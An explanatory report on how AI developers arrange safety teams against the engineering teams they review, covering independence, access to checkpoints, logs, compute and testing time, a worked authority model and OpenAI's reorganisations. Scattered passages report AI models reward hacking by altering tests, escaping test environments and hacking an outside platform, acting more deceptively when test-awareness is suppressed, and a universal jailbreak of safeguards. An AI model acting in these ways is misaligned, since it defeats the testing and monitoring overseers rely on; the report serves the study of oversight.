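# Organisational relationships between AI safety teams and the engineering teams they oversee

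## What safety teams and engineering teams do, and why one must check the other

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases advanced AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding tools. Some of its technical staff build the models, and others work on safety, which means finding, measuring or reducing the harm a model could do. Safety staff need the model, the computers that run it and the knowledge of the people who trained it, and they depend on the engineers for most of this. The company also expects safety staff to judge what the engineers have made, and sometimes to advise against releasing it. How the company arranges these two roles, colleague and judge, affects what safety staff learn, how early they learn it and what they can do about it.

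### The groups inside a developer

The engineering teams are the research, training, infrastructure and product staff who build and ship a model. Research and training staff choose the data and methods and run the training. At intervals during training, they save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Infrastructure staff run the chips, the storage and the internal tools that everyone in the company, including testers, needs to use a model. Product staff turn the model into something customers can use and work towards a launch date.

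In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described how it divides safety work among several teams. A preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Safety and alignment researchers look for ways to make models robust and keep them following human intent. Platform safety teams write the rules of use, monitor how people use released models, act against misuse and share what they learn with the other safety teams. The resulting protections are called safeguards, and they include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and limiting who gets access.

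Security staff guard the company's systems, above all the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the controls on unreleased weights include encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person.

Executives set budgets and decide on releases, and a board of directors oversees the executives. A person's reporting line is the chain of managers who set their work, appraisal and pay. Developers differ in which managers their safety teams report to. Some safety employees, called embedded staff, work inside an engineering team day to day.

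### Two jobs under one name

Safety work includes making a model safer, which is engineering, and judging whether the model is safe enough, which is oversight. An employee who trains a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes succeeds when the model improves. An employee who measures how often a determined user still gets the recipe, and asks whether the company can accept that rate, may succeed by reporting a result that nobody wanted.

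Some company policies explicitly separate the work of safety and engineering teams. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. Under Amazon's policy, the development team applies safeguards after evaluations show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In practice, many safety specialists have seen themselves mainly as builders or researchers. Schuett (2022) observed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely thought of risk management as their responsibility.

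The two jobs are hard to separate because they use the same evaluations. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes running evaluations throughout training and deployment to inform both training plans and launch plans. Testing during training is useful because a team that learns of a problem early can still change the data or the method, which usually takes less work than patching a finished model. But a test becomes less useful for judging a model once engineers have tuned the model to pass it, because passing may no longer be good evidence of how the model behaves outside the test.

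Self-review, which means judging work that one designed, built or advised on, is a problem for safety teams too. A safeguards team that certifies a misuse filter it built is reviewing its own work.

### One model, from late checkpoint to release

Larch, an invented model, is in its last weeks of training at an invented developer. The developer follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which names a document and a decision-maker for most of the steps. The details may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the industry follows the same broad pattern. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine have thresholds for dangerous capabilities and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

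Before anyone tests Larch, safety staff write a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Capability thresholds follow from the threat model. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model, one that opens a new kind of route to severe harm, also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, approves the threat models.

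The training team then gives the evaluators a late checkpoint of Larch and a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Refusals would hide what Larch can do, and a skilled attacker might find a way past them anyway. The evaluators also need the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. They run automated tests and report the scores. For each test, the company has set in advance a score that indicates Larch may have reached a threshold. A faulty setup can lower a score without anyone noticing, and even a sound test may miss abilities that users later draw out, so OpenAI treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do.

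The evaluators put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how they are interpreted. They need the engineers again here to explain odd results. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether Larch has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study. Suppose Larch scores slightly above the indicative level in biology. The group asks for a deeper study, outside biologists spend some weeks trying to get useful help from the model, and the group concludes that Larch is High.

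Meanwhile, the engineers want to use Larch for their own coding, which needs a review too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off test environments, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A release gate is a point at which a model may not proceed until a named person or body approves, so Larch must pass one gate before colleagues may use it and another before customers may. For the first, the engineers supply the model and records of how it behaved in training, and safety staff judge whether the monitoring and other protections suit the access it is about to get. OpenAI may take such decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic, another large developer, also reviews models before internal use, and its *Risk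 Report* (2026) has a section on that process.

Most of the work for the outside release now goes back to the builders. Training staff teach Larch to refuse dangerous biology requests. Safeguards staff build a monitor that reads requests and answers, product staff restrict some features to vetted customers, and security staff tighten the protection of the weights. Testers then try to break each of these safeguards. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that each protection works, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. The report should also state the limits of its evidence.

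The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower launch. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. The executive may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a launch. A board committee can request information, review the decision and, if necessary, have the board reverse it.

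When the developer releases Larch, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Staff who monitor Larch's use report their findings to the safety teams. If product staff later want to let customers retrain Larch on their own data, that may count as a new deployment, and the old reports may no longer cover it.

For the most capable models, a safety check at the end of this path comes too late. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement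 learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive and structured argument from evidence about a system's risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If developers work this way, safety staff will need checkpoints and explanations many times during a run, and a late answer will delay training as well as launch.

### Closeness and distance

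In Larch's case the chief executive has formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Real authority is effective control over a decision, and it usually goes to whoever holds the information. The chief executive has no time to repeat the tests and relies on the Safety Advisory Group, which relies on the two reports. The evaluators who wrote them relied on the training team for a checkpoint and for an account of how the team had made it. Much of the real authority over the release may therefore lie with the people whose work is under review, even if nobody has tried to mislead anyone.

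The natural remedy is to move safety staff closer to the engineers. An evaluator who sits with the training team hears in the second week that the new data contain a large set of virology papers, and can propose removing some of them before training continues. An evaluator who first sees Larch as a late checkpoint can ask only for refusals and filters. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, also gave this kind of early influence as a reason for tying safety more closely to research, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish daily Yeniçağ. Evaluators who work at a greater distance know less about the project. Schuett notes that external auditors may lack important context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive projects, and that an audit usually captures a single moment.

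But evaluators who work closely with a team become less willing to object to its work. An evaluator who sits with the training team eats lunch with its members, shares their deadline and will need their help on the next model. Schuett reviews a criticism from banking that risk staff who worked too closely with profit-seeking colleagues could adopt their attitude to risk. Someone further away finds it easier to write that a colleague's safeguard has failed.

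Schuett also reports the criticism that reviewers may not realise they see only what the people under review choose to show them. Moving reviewers further from the team they review does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Other industries often divide the task instead. The three lines model separates those who own a risk, those who advise on and challenge its handling, and internal audit, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of management.

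### Four kinds of independence

Independence here means that reviewers are not controlled by the people whose work they judge and do not depend on them for resources or rewards. A reviewer may have one kind of independence without another.

- Independence of management: the reviewer does not answer to the managers whose decision is under review. The Safety Advisory Group lacks this in part, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair as well as receiving its advice.
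- Independence of resources: the reviewer has a budget, staff and computing power that the people under review cannot withhold. An evaluation team that must borrow chips from the training team in launch week does not have it.
- Independence of information: the reviewer can look without asking. Evaluators who can open any checkpoint and any training log have it, and evaluators who wait for the training team to send them one do not.
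- Independence of reward: the reviewer's pay and promotion do not turn on the verdict. The evaluator's bonus is the same whether Larch ships in June or in September.

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one way and dependent on it in another. An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation but has continuing access inside the developer. No manager at the developer decides this person's promotion, but the developer controls what the person can see and use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of what such assessors receive, depending on the needs of each evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and talks with engineers. OpenAI also supplies the computing power for tests by one of the assessing organisations, Apollo Research. An evaluator on the developer's own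 staff may be free to read every log but depend for promotion on a vice-president who wants the launch to go ahead.

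## What safety staff need from engineers: data, access, computing power and time

To judge a model such as Larch, a safety team needs six things that engineers and their managers largely control: checkpoints, training data and logs, monitoring records, computing power, the engineers' help, and enough days before launch. If a team has too little of any of these, it can still run tests and publish scores, but the scores support weaker claims. Readers can often find the weakness in the system card.

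### Checkpoints, with and without safeguards

The training team decides which checkpoints to save and when to hand them over. Testers want both the version that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which almost never refuses. Anthropic tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The fully trained model refused to take part in a harmful influence campaign, and the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one autonomously. Without a helpful-only version, a safety team can report in the system card how often a model refuses, but not whether it is capable of harm. The card should include a measure of ability because anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

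Some experiments also need access to the model's inner workings, which a chat window does not provide. According to the website All Things How, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models.

The final version of a model exists only when training ends, which may be days before launch, so testers often work on an earlier checkpoint. Whether their results apply to the final model depends on how the model changes after that checkpoint. After training a model on a huge body of text, developers put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. A checkpoint from the middle of post-training may lack skills that the model gains in the last weeks.

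Suppose, to use invented figures, that a biology test has an alarm level of 70 points and that none of the developer's earlier models gained more than 10 points between this stage and release. The team can reasonably claim that the released model will stay below 70 if Larch's checkpoint scores 40, but not if it scores 63. When the margin is wide, an unhurried test of a nearly finished model may well be more useful than a rushed test of the finished one.

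Margins help much less with safeguards, because one late change to a filter can open a new gap. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix in the final launch configuration. But the institute could not properly test that configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claims about the safeguards it shipped. For its later model Astra, OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which catches old gaps that reopen but not new ones.

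A result in a system card is a warning sign when it is unclear which version of the model produced it. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that the data in OpenAI's card for o1, a model from late 2024, did not reflect the version the company released.

### Training data and logs

Research and training staff keep records of what went into a model, which behaviour earned rewards, and how the model acted during training. Safety staff need these records to interpret test scores. If a test's questions and answers were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. The records also show whether safety training has tuned the model to a particular refusal test.

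Logs also record behaviour that the finished model may no longer show. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4a*, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview drew partly on reward hacking during training. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Later training may remove this behaviour, or may only teach the model to avoid it where it is likely to be caught. A team with only the finished model will find it hard to tell which has happened.

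A safety team without the training logs can describe an odd behaviour in the system card but cannot trace where in training it began. Engineers are best placed to notice when the team lacks a log it needs, because testers may never learn that a particular log exists, even though they know at once when a checkpoint has not arrived.

### Monitoring records

Infrastructure and security staff usually run the systems that record what a model does in use, including its use by employees before launch. These records cover behaviour that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, writing about models that work alone for long periods, OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back a deployment. Such models have more chances to take unwanted actions, and tests of shorter tasks may not reveal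 them.

That same month, OpenAI's staff learned that its models had broken out of a test environment for a second time only when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, described this at a conference in August. Either the records were missing or nobody had read them in time. A safety team in that position has no basis for saying that a model stayed within its limits during testing.

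OpenAI's protections for Astra, which it released in September, include monitoring full "trajectories" (every step the model takes) and the reasoning it writes out along the way. OpenAI also lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. These protect against theft and escape, but they also give whoever holds the keys some control over when a tester can open a model.

A shortage of monitoring records can be obvious from a system card. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to comment on a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Mythos Preview's comment was that the evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier releases, and Anthropic broadly agreed, according to All Things How.

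### Computing power

Computing power limits how rare a failure testers can find. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran what it called a "lightweight" check for whether the model had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities, which would make its scores too low. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random and had another model grade them, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from the final checkpoint, a helpful-only one and two partly trained ones. Even if a perfect grader found nothing in 1,000 random transcripts, that would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In a system card, small samples and few attempts per task are the usual signs that computing power or time ran short.

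The best-documented shortage of computing power for safety work is in research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than humans, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, as OpenAI was breaking up the team, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

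They also said that OpenAI set budgets for computing power every quarter and let researchers ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but that senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team of about 25 published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power delayed its more ambitious ideas.

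Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and with Sutskever sidelined, the team had nobody with enough standing in the company to argue for its share. Another source said that the problem had existed from the start.

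OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. The reply, as Kahn quotes it, includes no figure for computing power. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of computing power was 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

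The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the 20% meant a fifth of capacity each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, a share of 1% to 2% in the first year would have been on schedule, but the team did not last until the fourth year. A pledge of a set number of chip-hours per quarter, with a named executive responsible for providing them, would have let the team show a shortfall after three months.

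Readers can hardly detect a shortage of computing power for safety research from a system card, because the card lists existing methods and omits those that a research team never had the chips to develop.

### Engineers' help

Evaluators need someone who knows the model to set up its tools and find the prompts that bring out its best work. In the weeks before a launch, engineers' managers decide whose questions their engineers answer first. Mistakes in the setup can lower a score, so an implausibly low score in a system card is a warning that the model may have been set up badly. thezvi thought o1 did so poorly on many of the dangerous-capability tests that he would not take them seriously as assessments.

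At OpenAI, this dependence extends to the published figures. Fortune (2026) reported when Astra came out that different research teams calculate the scores for different metrics and send them to a central team. OpenAI states that the scores are the maximum at any level of effort and that the models most customers use may perform slightly differently. The maximum is the right figure for a dangerous ability, but the worst result is more useful for assessing a safeguard.

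### Days before launch

Executives set launch dates, and much of the testing comes last, so if training overruns and the date does not move, testers have less time. Automated tests may finish in hours, but experts trying to break a safeguard need longer, and some findings come late. Testers of GPT-4 discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

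The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing procedure to meet the May launch date that leaders had set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best approach. The team had known in April that time would be tight. It agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little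 time with the results. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She said the company would allow more time in future.

The fallback was a good idea. If the newer version had tested badly, OpenAI could still have launched with an older one, so evaluators had less reason to fear reporting a bad result. But the fallback did not help the advisers who had to interpret the results in a hurry.

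The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the testing (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 underwent six months of tests, while testers of the new o3 model had days.

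Besides time, the complaints concerned which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models, because a malicious user might give a model extra training on, say, virology. Such tests take custom data, outside experts and engineers' time. The company had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result of this kind for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, also called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one evaluated.

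OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard required the extra training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's practices remained "really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing was not very fair. The company published a revised Preparedness Framework the same day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but objected that it had quietly dropped the promise to test specially trained versions.

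Automation may well explain why a set of test questions now takes days instead of months, but not why the tests of specially trained models were missing. The claim that two versions are nearly identical may also be true, but a safety team would need the training logs to check it. Test periods did not shrink steadily from then on, since METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025.

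In 2026 Anthropic began to write about time pressure in its system cards. The February card for Opus 4.6 has a section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure" in its chapter on the release decision. thezvi observed that even Anthropic now went only a month or two between releases and gave outside testers only days, and that Claude models did most of the evaluating with little or no human supervision. Mythos Preview, commenting on Opus 4.7, wrote that the assessment had been done under time pressure and that some questions about the model's awareness of being tested remained open. These admissions help readers decide how far to trust the results, but they were published with the releases and did not delay them.

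OpenAI's change for Astra may do more. Employees could not use the model internally until it had been through an alignment evaluation. Under this rule, engineers who want to use a new model for their own work have a reason to get the evaluators what they need.

### Aghion and Tirole's model of authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how a lack of information affects the right to decide. In the model, a principal, such as a board, has formal authority, and an agent, such as a manager, investigates possible projects and recommends one. Here the principal is a safety body with a veto, the agent is the engineering team, and a project is one way of releasing Larch, with a particular checkpoint, set of safeguards and group of customers. A veto can only block a release, so the comparison assumes that the safety body can keep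 refusing until the engineers offer the version it prefers.

There are at least three possible projects, which at first look alike. Some are bad enough that neither side would pick a project without knowing which is which. Doing nothing is worth zero to both sides. The safety body's favourite project is worth B to it, and the engineers' favourite, which may be a different project, is worth b to them in reputation, career or interesting work. If the engineers' favourite is chosen, the safety body expects a fraction α of B. If the safety body's favourite is chosen, the engineers expect a fraction β of b. Both fractions are greater than 0 and at most 1, and a higher fraction means that the two sides' interests are closer.

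Each side can investigate the projects. The safety body has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the engineers have probability e. Each side otherwise learns nothing. The effort required, C(E) for the safety body and c(e) for the engineers, rises more and more steeply as the probability increases. In the basic model the engineers' pay is fixed, and nobody can describe the projects well enough in advance to write a contract about them, so the company can decide only who has the right to choose a project.

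An informed safety body picks its favourite. An uninformed one accepts what informed engineers propose, since αB is better than nothing. If neither side knows anything, nothing goes ahead. The expected payoffs are:

- Safety body: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)
- Engineers: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

If the company gives the engineers the formal right to choose, their favourite wins whenever they are informed, and the safety body's information counts only when they are not. The payoffs become:

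- Safety body: eαB + (1 − e)EB − C(E)
- Engineers: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − c(e)

In an invented example, a developer's safety body holds the veto and is informed with probability 0.3, while the engineers are informed with probability 0.9. The safety body makes the real decision in 30% of cases. In 63% (0.7 × 0.9) it is uninformed and approves what the engineers want, and in the remaining 7% (0.7 × 0.1) neither side is informed and nothing proceeds. The engineers therefore have real authority about twice as often as the safety body, although they have no formal authority. If better access and more computing power raise the safety body's probability of being informed to 0.6, it decides in 60% of cases and approves uninformed in 36%, and nothing proceeds in 4%.

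### Why closer oversight can weaken the engineers' effort

In the model, the engineers' investigative effort e falls as E rises, whereas the second calculation held it constant. Their findings benefit them only when the safety body is uninformed and cannot overrule them, so they add effort until the burden of a little more equals (1 − E)b.

Suppose the engineers' cost grows with the square of their effort. Their effort is then proportional to 1 − E, so when the safety body's E rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the engineers' probability of being informed drops from 0.9 to about 0.51. The table shows the outcomes in this invented case. The value to the safety body is given as a share of B, before subtracting the cost of its own investigation.

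| | Safety body decides | Safety body approves uninformed | Nothing proceeds | Value if α = 0.5 | Value if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.3, e = 0.9 | 30% | 63% | 7% | 62% | 87% |
| E = 0.6, e still 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 78% | 92% |
| E = 0.6, e falls to 0.51 | 60% | 21% | 19% | 70% | 79% |

Closer oversight is worth the lost effort when the engineers' interests are only half in line with the safety body's. It does harm when their interests are nearly the same, because the safety body loses the work of engineers who would mostly have chosen well. With these figures, the benefit of oversight equals the loss from reduced effort at an α of about 0.71.

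Aghion and Tirole limit the result to work in which someone has to find out what the good options are. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking makes people behave better. Both kinds of work occur at an AI developer. Switching off a model's monitoring is like embezzlement, so inspectors can enforce a rule against it as closely as they like. Finding new ways in which Larch might fail depends on initiative, and engineers have less reason to think about safeguards if they expect to lose every argument about them.

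The model also helps predict whether engineers will hand over their logs. Suppose they can share something that makes the safety body's investigation easier. Under a veto, they gain from sharing only if β is greater than e. Well-informed engineers, with e at 0.9, would need to expect more than 90% of their preferred benefit from the safety body's choice. Otherwise they do better to keep quiet. If the engineers hold the right to choose, they always gain a little from a better-informed colleague, as long as sharing has no downside for them. A veto may therefore leave safety staff without the information they need to use it, unless they can open the logs without asking.

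Urgency makes this worse. In one version of the model, the principal starts checking only after the agent has made a proposal. The principal then has reason to look only briefly at a product that will soon be out of date, and a principal who trusts the agent enough approves without looking at all. Aghion and Tirole compare this to outside members of a thesis jury, who wait for the finished document and then have little choice but to accept it. The Safety Advisory Group was in much the same position with GPT-4o.

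All this is theory, the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and real authority is difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole note that counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate is not enough, because people stop making proposals they expect to be rejected.

### When the default is "no release without evidence"

In the basic model, nothing happens when neither side is informed. A company with an announced launch date often does the opposite and releases the product unless somebody shows a reason to stop. In the invented example with E at 0.3, the 7% of cases where neither side is informed would then ship as well, and the safety body would know nothing useful about 70% of launches.

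A rule of "no release without evidence" also changes what happens in the 63% of cases. The safety body approved those because an average proposal was better for it than no release. That reasoning fails if one of the plausible proposals would do serious harm. Aghion and Tirole consider such a case in a footnote. If the principal can verify what the agent discloses, even an uninformed principal can refuse everything until the agent produces information that rules out the harmful project. If the engineers can do this in two-thirds of the 63%, 42% of all cases go ahead on evidence and 21% wait. The 7% where nobody knows anything also wait, which brings the total to 28%.

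The rule gives engineers a reason to keep good logs and hand over checkpoints early, because a gap in the evidence now delays their own launch. Engineers can still choose among the options that their evidence has shown to be harmless, so the safety body does not get to pick its favourite version of Larch. The rule works only with evidence that safety staff can check, such as a checkpoint on which they can rerun the test, rather than a score on a slide. The drawback is that it delays launches, including those of some models that would have done no harm.

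## Where safety teams sit: separate, embedded or merged with research

Whom safety testers report to largely determines how their findings about a model reach someone who can act on them. A developer can run safety as a separate organisation with its own head, place safety staff inside the engineering teams, put safety under the head of research, or keep a central safety team and assign some of its members to product groups. Large developers often mix these arrangements, and OpenAI has changed its mix almost every year.

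### How a finding travels

Suppose a tester runs the model Larch on coding tasks in a sealed-off environment and sees in the records that it has downloaded a file from the open internet. The tester can do little alone. An infrastructure engineer can close the network gap, the training lead can stop rewarding runs in which the model gets out of the environment, and the chief executive can postpone the launch. If the tester and the engineers disagree about how serious the download is, the dispute normally goes to the first manager they share and no higher.

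In a separate safety organisation, that shared manager is the chief executive. The tester tells a safety manager, who tells the head of safety, who takes the finding to the chief executive or the head of research. Research managers then pass an instruction down to the engineer who can close the gap. Nobody with a launch date to defend can stop the finding before it reaches the top. But the route is long and every manager on it summarises, so "Larch fetched a file through the package server at 2 a.m." may reach the chief executive as "some containment issues in testing". It may not get there at all if the head of safety has three worse problems to raise that week. A tester who lacks the log that shows the download may also have nothing to report in the first place.

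An embedded tester sits with the training team, so one who discovers a download through a gap in the network restrictions can tell the team's lead the same afternoon. The lead can have the gap closed by evening, which is why many engineers prefer this arrangement. However, the finding tends to get lost after the repair. If nobody writes it up, other teams with the same network design never hear of it, and the people who review the release read about a run without incidents. The lead may also decide that the download was harmless, and the tester may be reluctant to object if the lead writes their appraisal. Some companies therefore give embedded staff a second manager in a safety organisation, to whom they must report certain findings whatever the team lead thinks.

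When the safety team reports to the head of research, a tester's report passes through only a safety manager before it reaches the head of research, who can order the training lead to change course and controls checkpoints, chips and engineers' time. The decision then rests with someone who is also responsible for the quality and timing of the next model. If the head of research decides that training can continue, the chief executive may hear about the problem only after research has dealt with it, or not at all.

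When a central team has members in the product groups, a tester reports a finding to both the product manager and the central team. The central team may know that three other groups have reported similar downloads, a pattern no single group could spot. When this arrangement fails, it is usually because the product manager and the central team each assume the other is handling the problem. Members posted to product groups are also in the wrong place to catch some problems, since Larch may get out of its test environment months before any product group uses it.

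Suppose, to use invented figures, that an unwelcome finding has a 90% chance of surviving each handover. It then gets through a long route with four handovers 66% of the time and a short route with two handovers 81% of the time. If one of the two people on the short route has a launch to protect and passes on only 60% of unwelcome findings, the short route's rate falls to 54%, below the long route's. A tester who can use both routes then gets a finding through about 84% of the time, provided the routes fail independently. If both routes run through the same vice-president, who passes on 60% of unwelcome findings, the tester's rate can't exceed 60%, and adding more channels through that vice-president doesn't raise the limit.

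### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has tried most of these arrangements. In December 2023 it divided safety work mainly by how far ahead each team looked. Safety Systems worked to prevent misuse of existing models and products, and Superalignment worked on future ones, according to *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A third team, Preparedness, covered models that were nearly finished.

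Until the boardroom dispute of November 2023, Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, could take the Superalignment team's disagreements straight to the other executives. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, and presented the change as a deeper integration of the team's work into its research. The researchers who stayed joined teams whose managers also had other priorities. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work, left for Anthropic that August.

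In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. The team did not test models and could not hold back a release, so breaking it up did not remove any step in handling a finding about Larch. But OpenAI lost a group that worked on questions broader than any single model, such as whether the company has enough security staff for the models it plans to train in two years.

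OpenAI expanded its safety committees while it was closing safety teams. In May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September it turned this into a committee of directors without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. At a lower level, the Safety Advisory Group took on more of the running of the Preparedness Framework. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that the head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to other work at the company and that the group now governed the framework. However, the group's members have other jobs and rely on other people to bring unusual results to them.

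OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Its half-dozen or so members moved elsewhere in the company, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, though commentators often list it among the safety teams OpenAI has shut. If OpenAI's description is right, the team's name is misleading, and its closure is weak evidence about the company's ability to check its models.

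In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams to report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a successor. Stan (2026) relayed these details from Wired in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* and counted the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke had run safety systems since 2024, and his work covered training models to behave well as well as preparedness evaluations, so he was already responsible for both development and evaluation.

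After the move, a tester's report about Larch would go to Jain and then to Glaese, the first manager with authority over both testers and researchers. She could settle a dispute about a download in one meeting, without anyone above her learning of it.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and reassigned its areas, including biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

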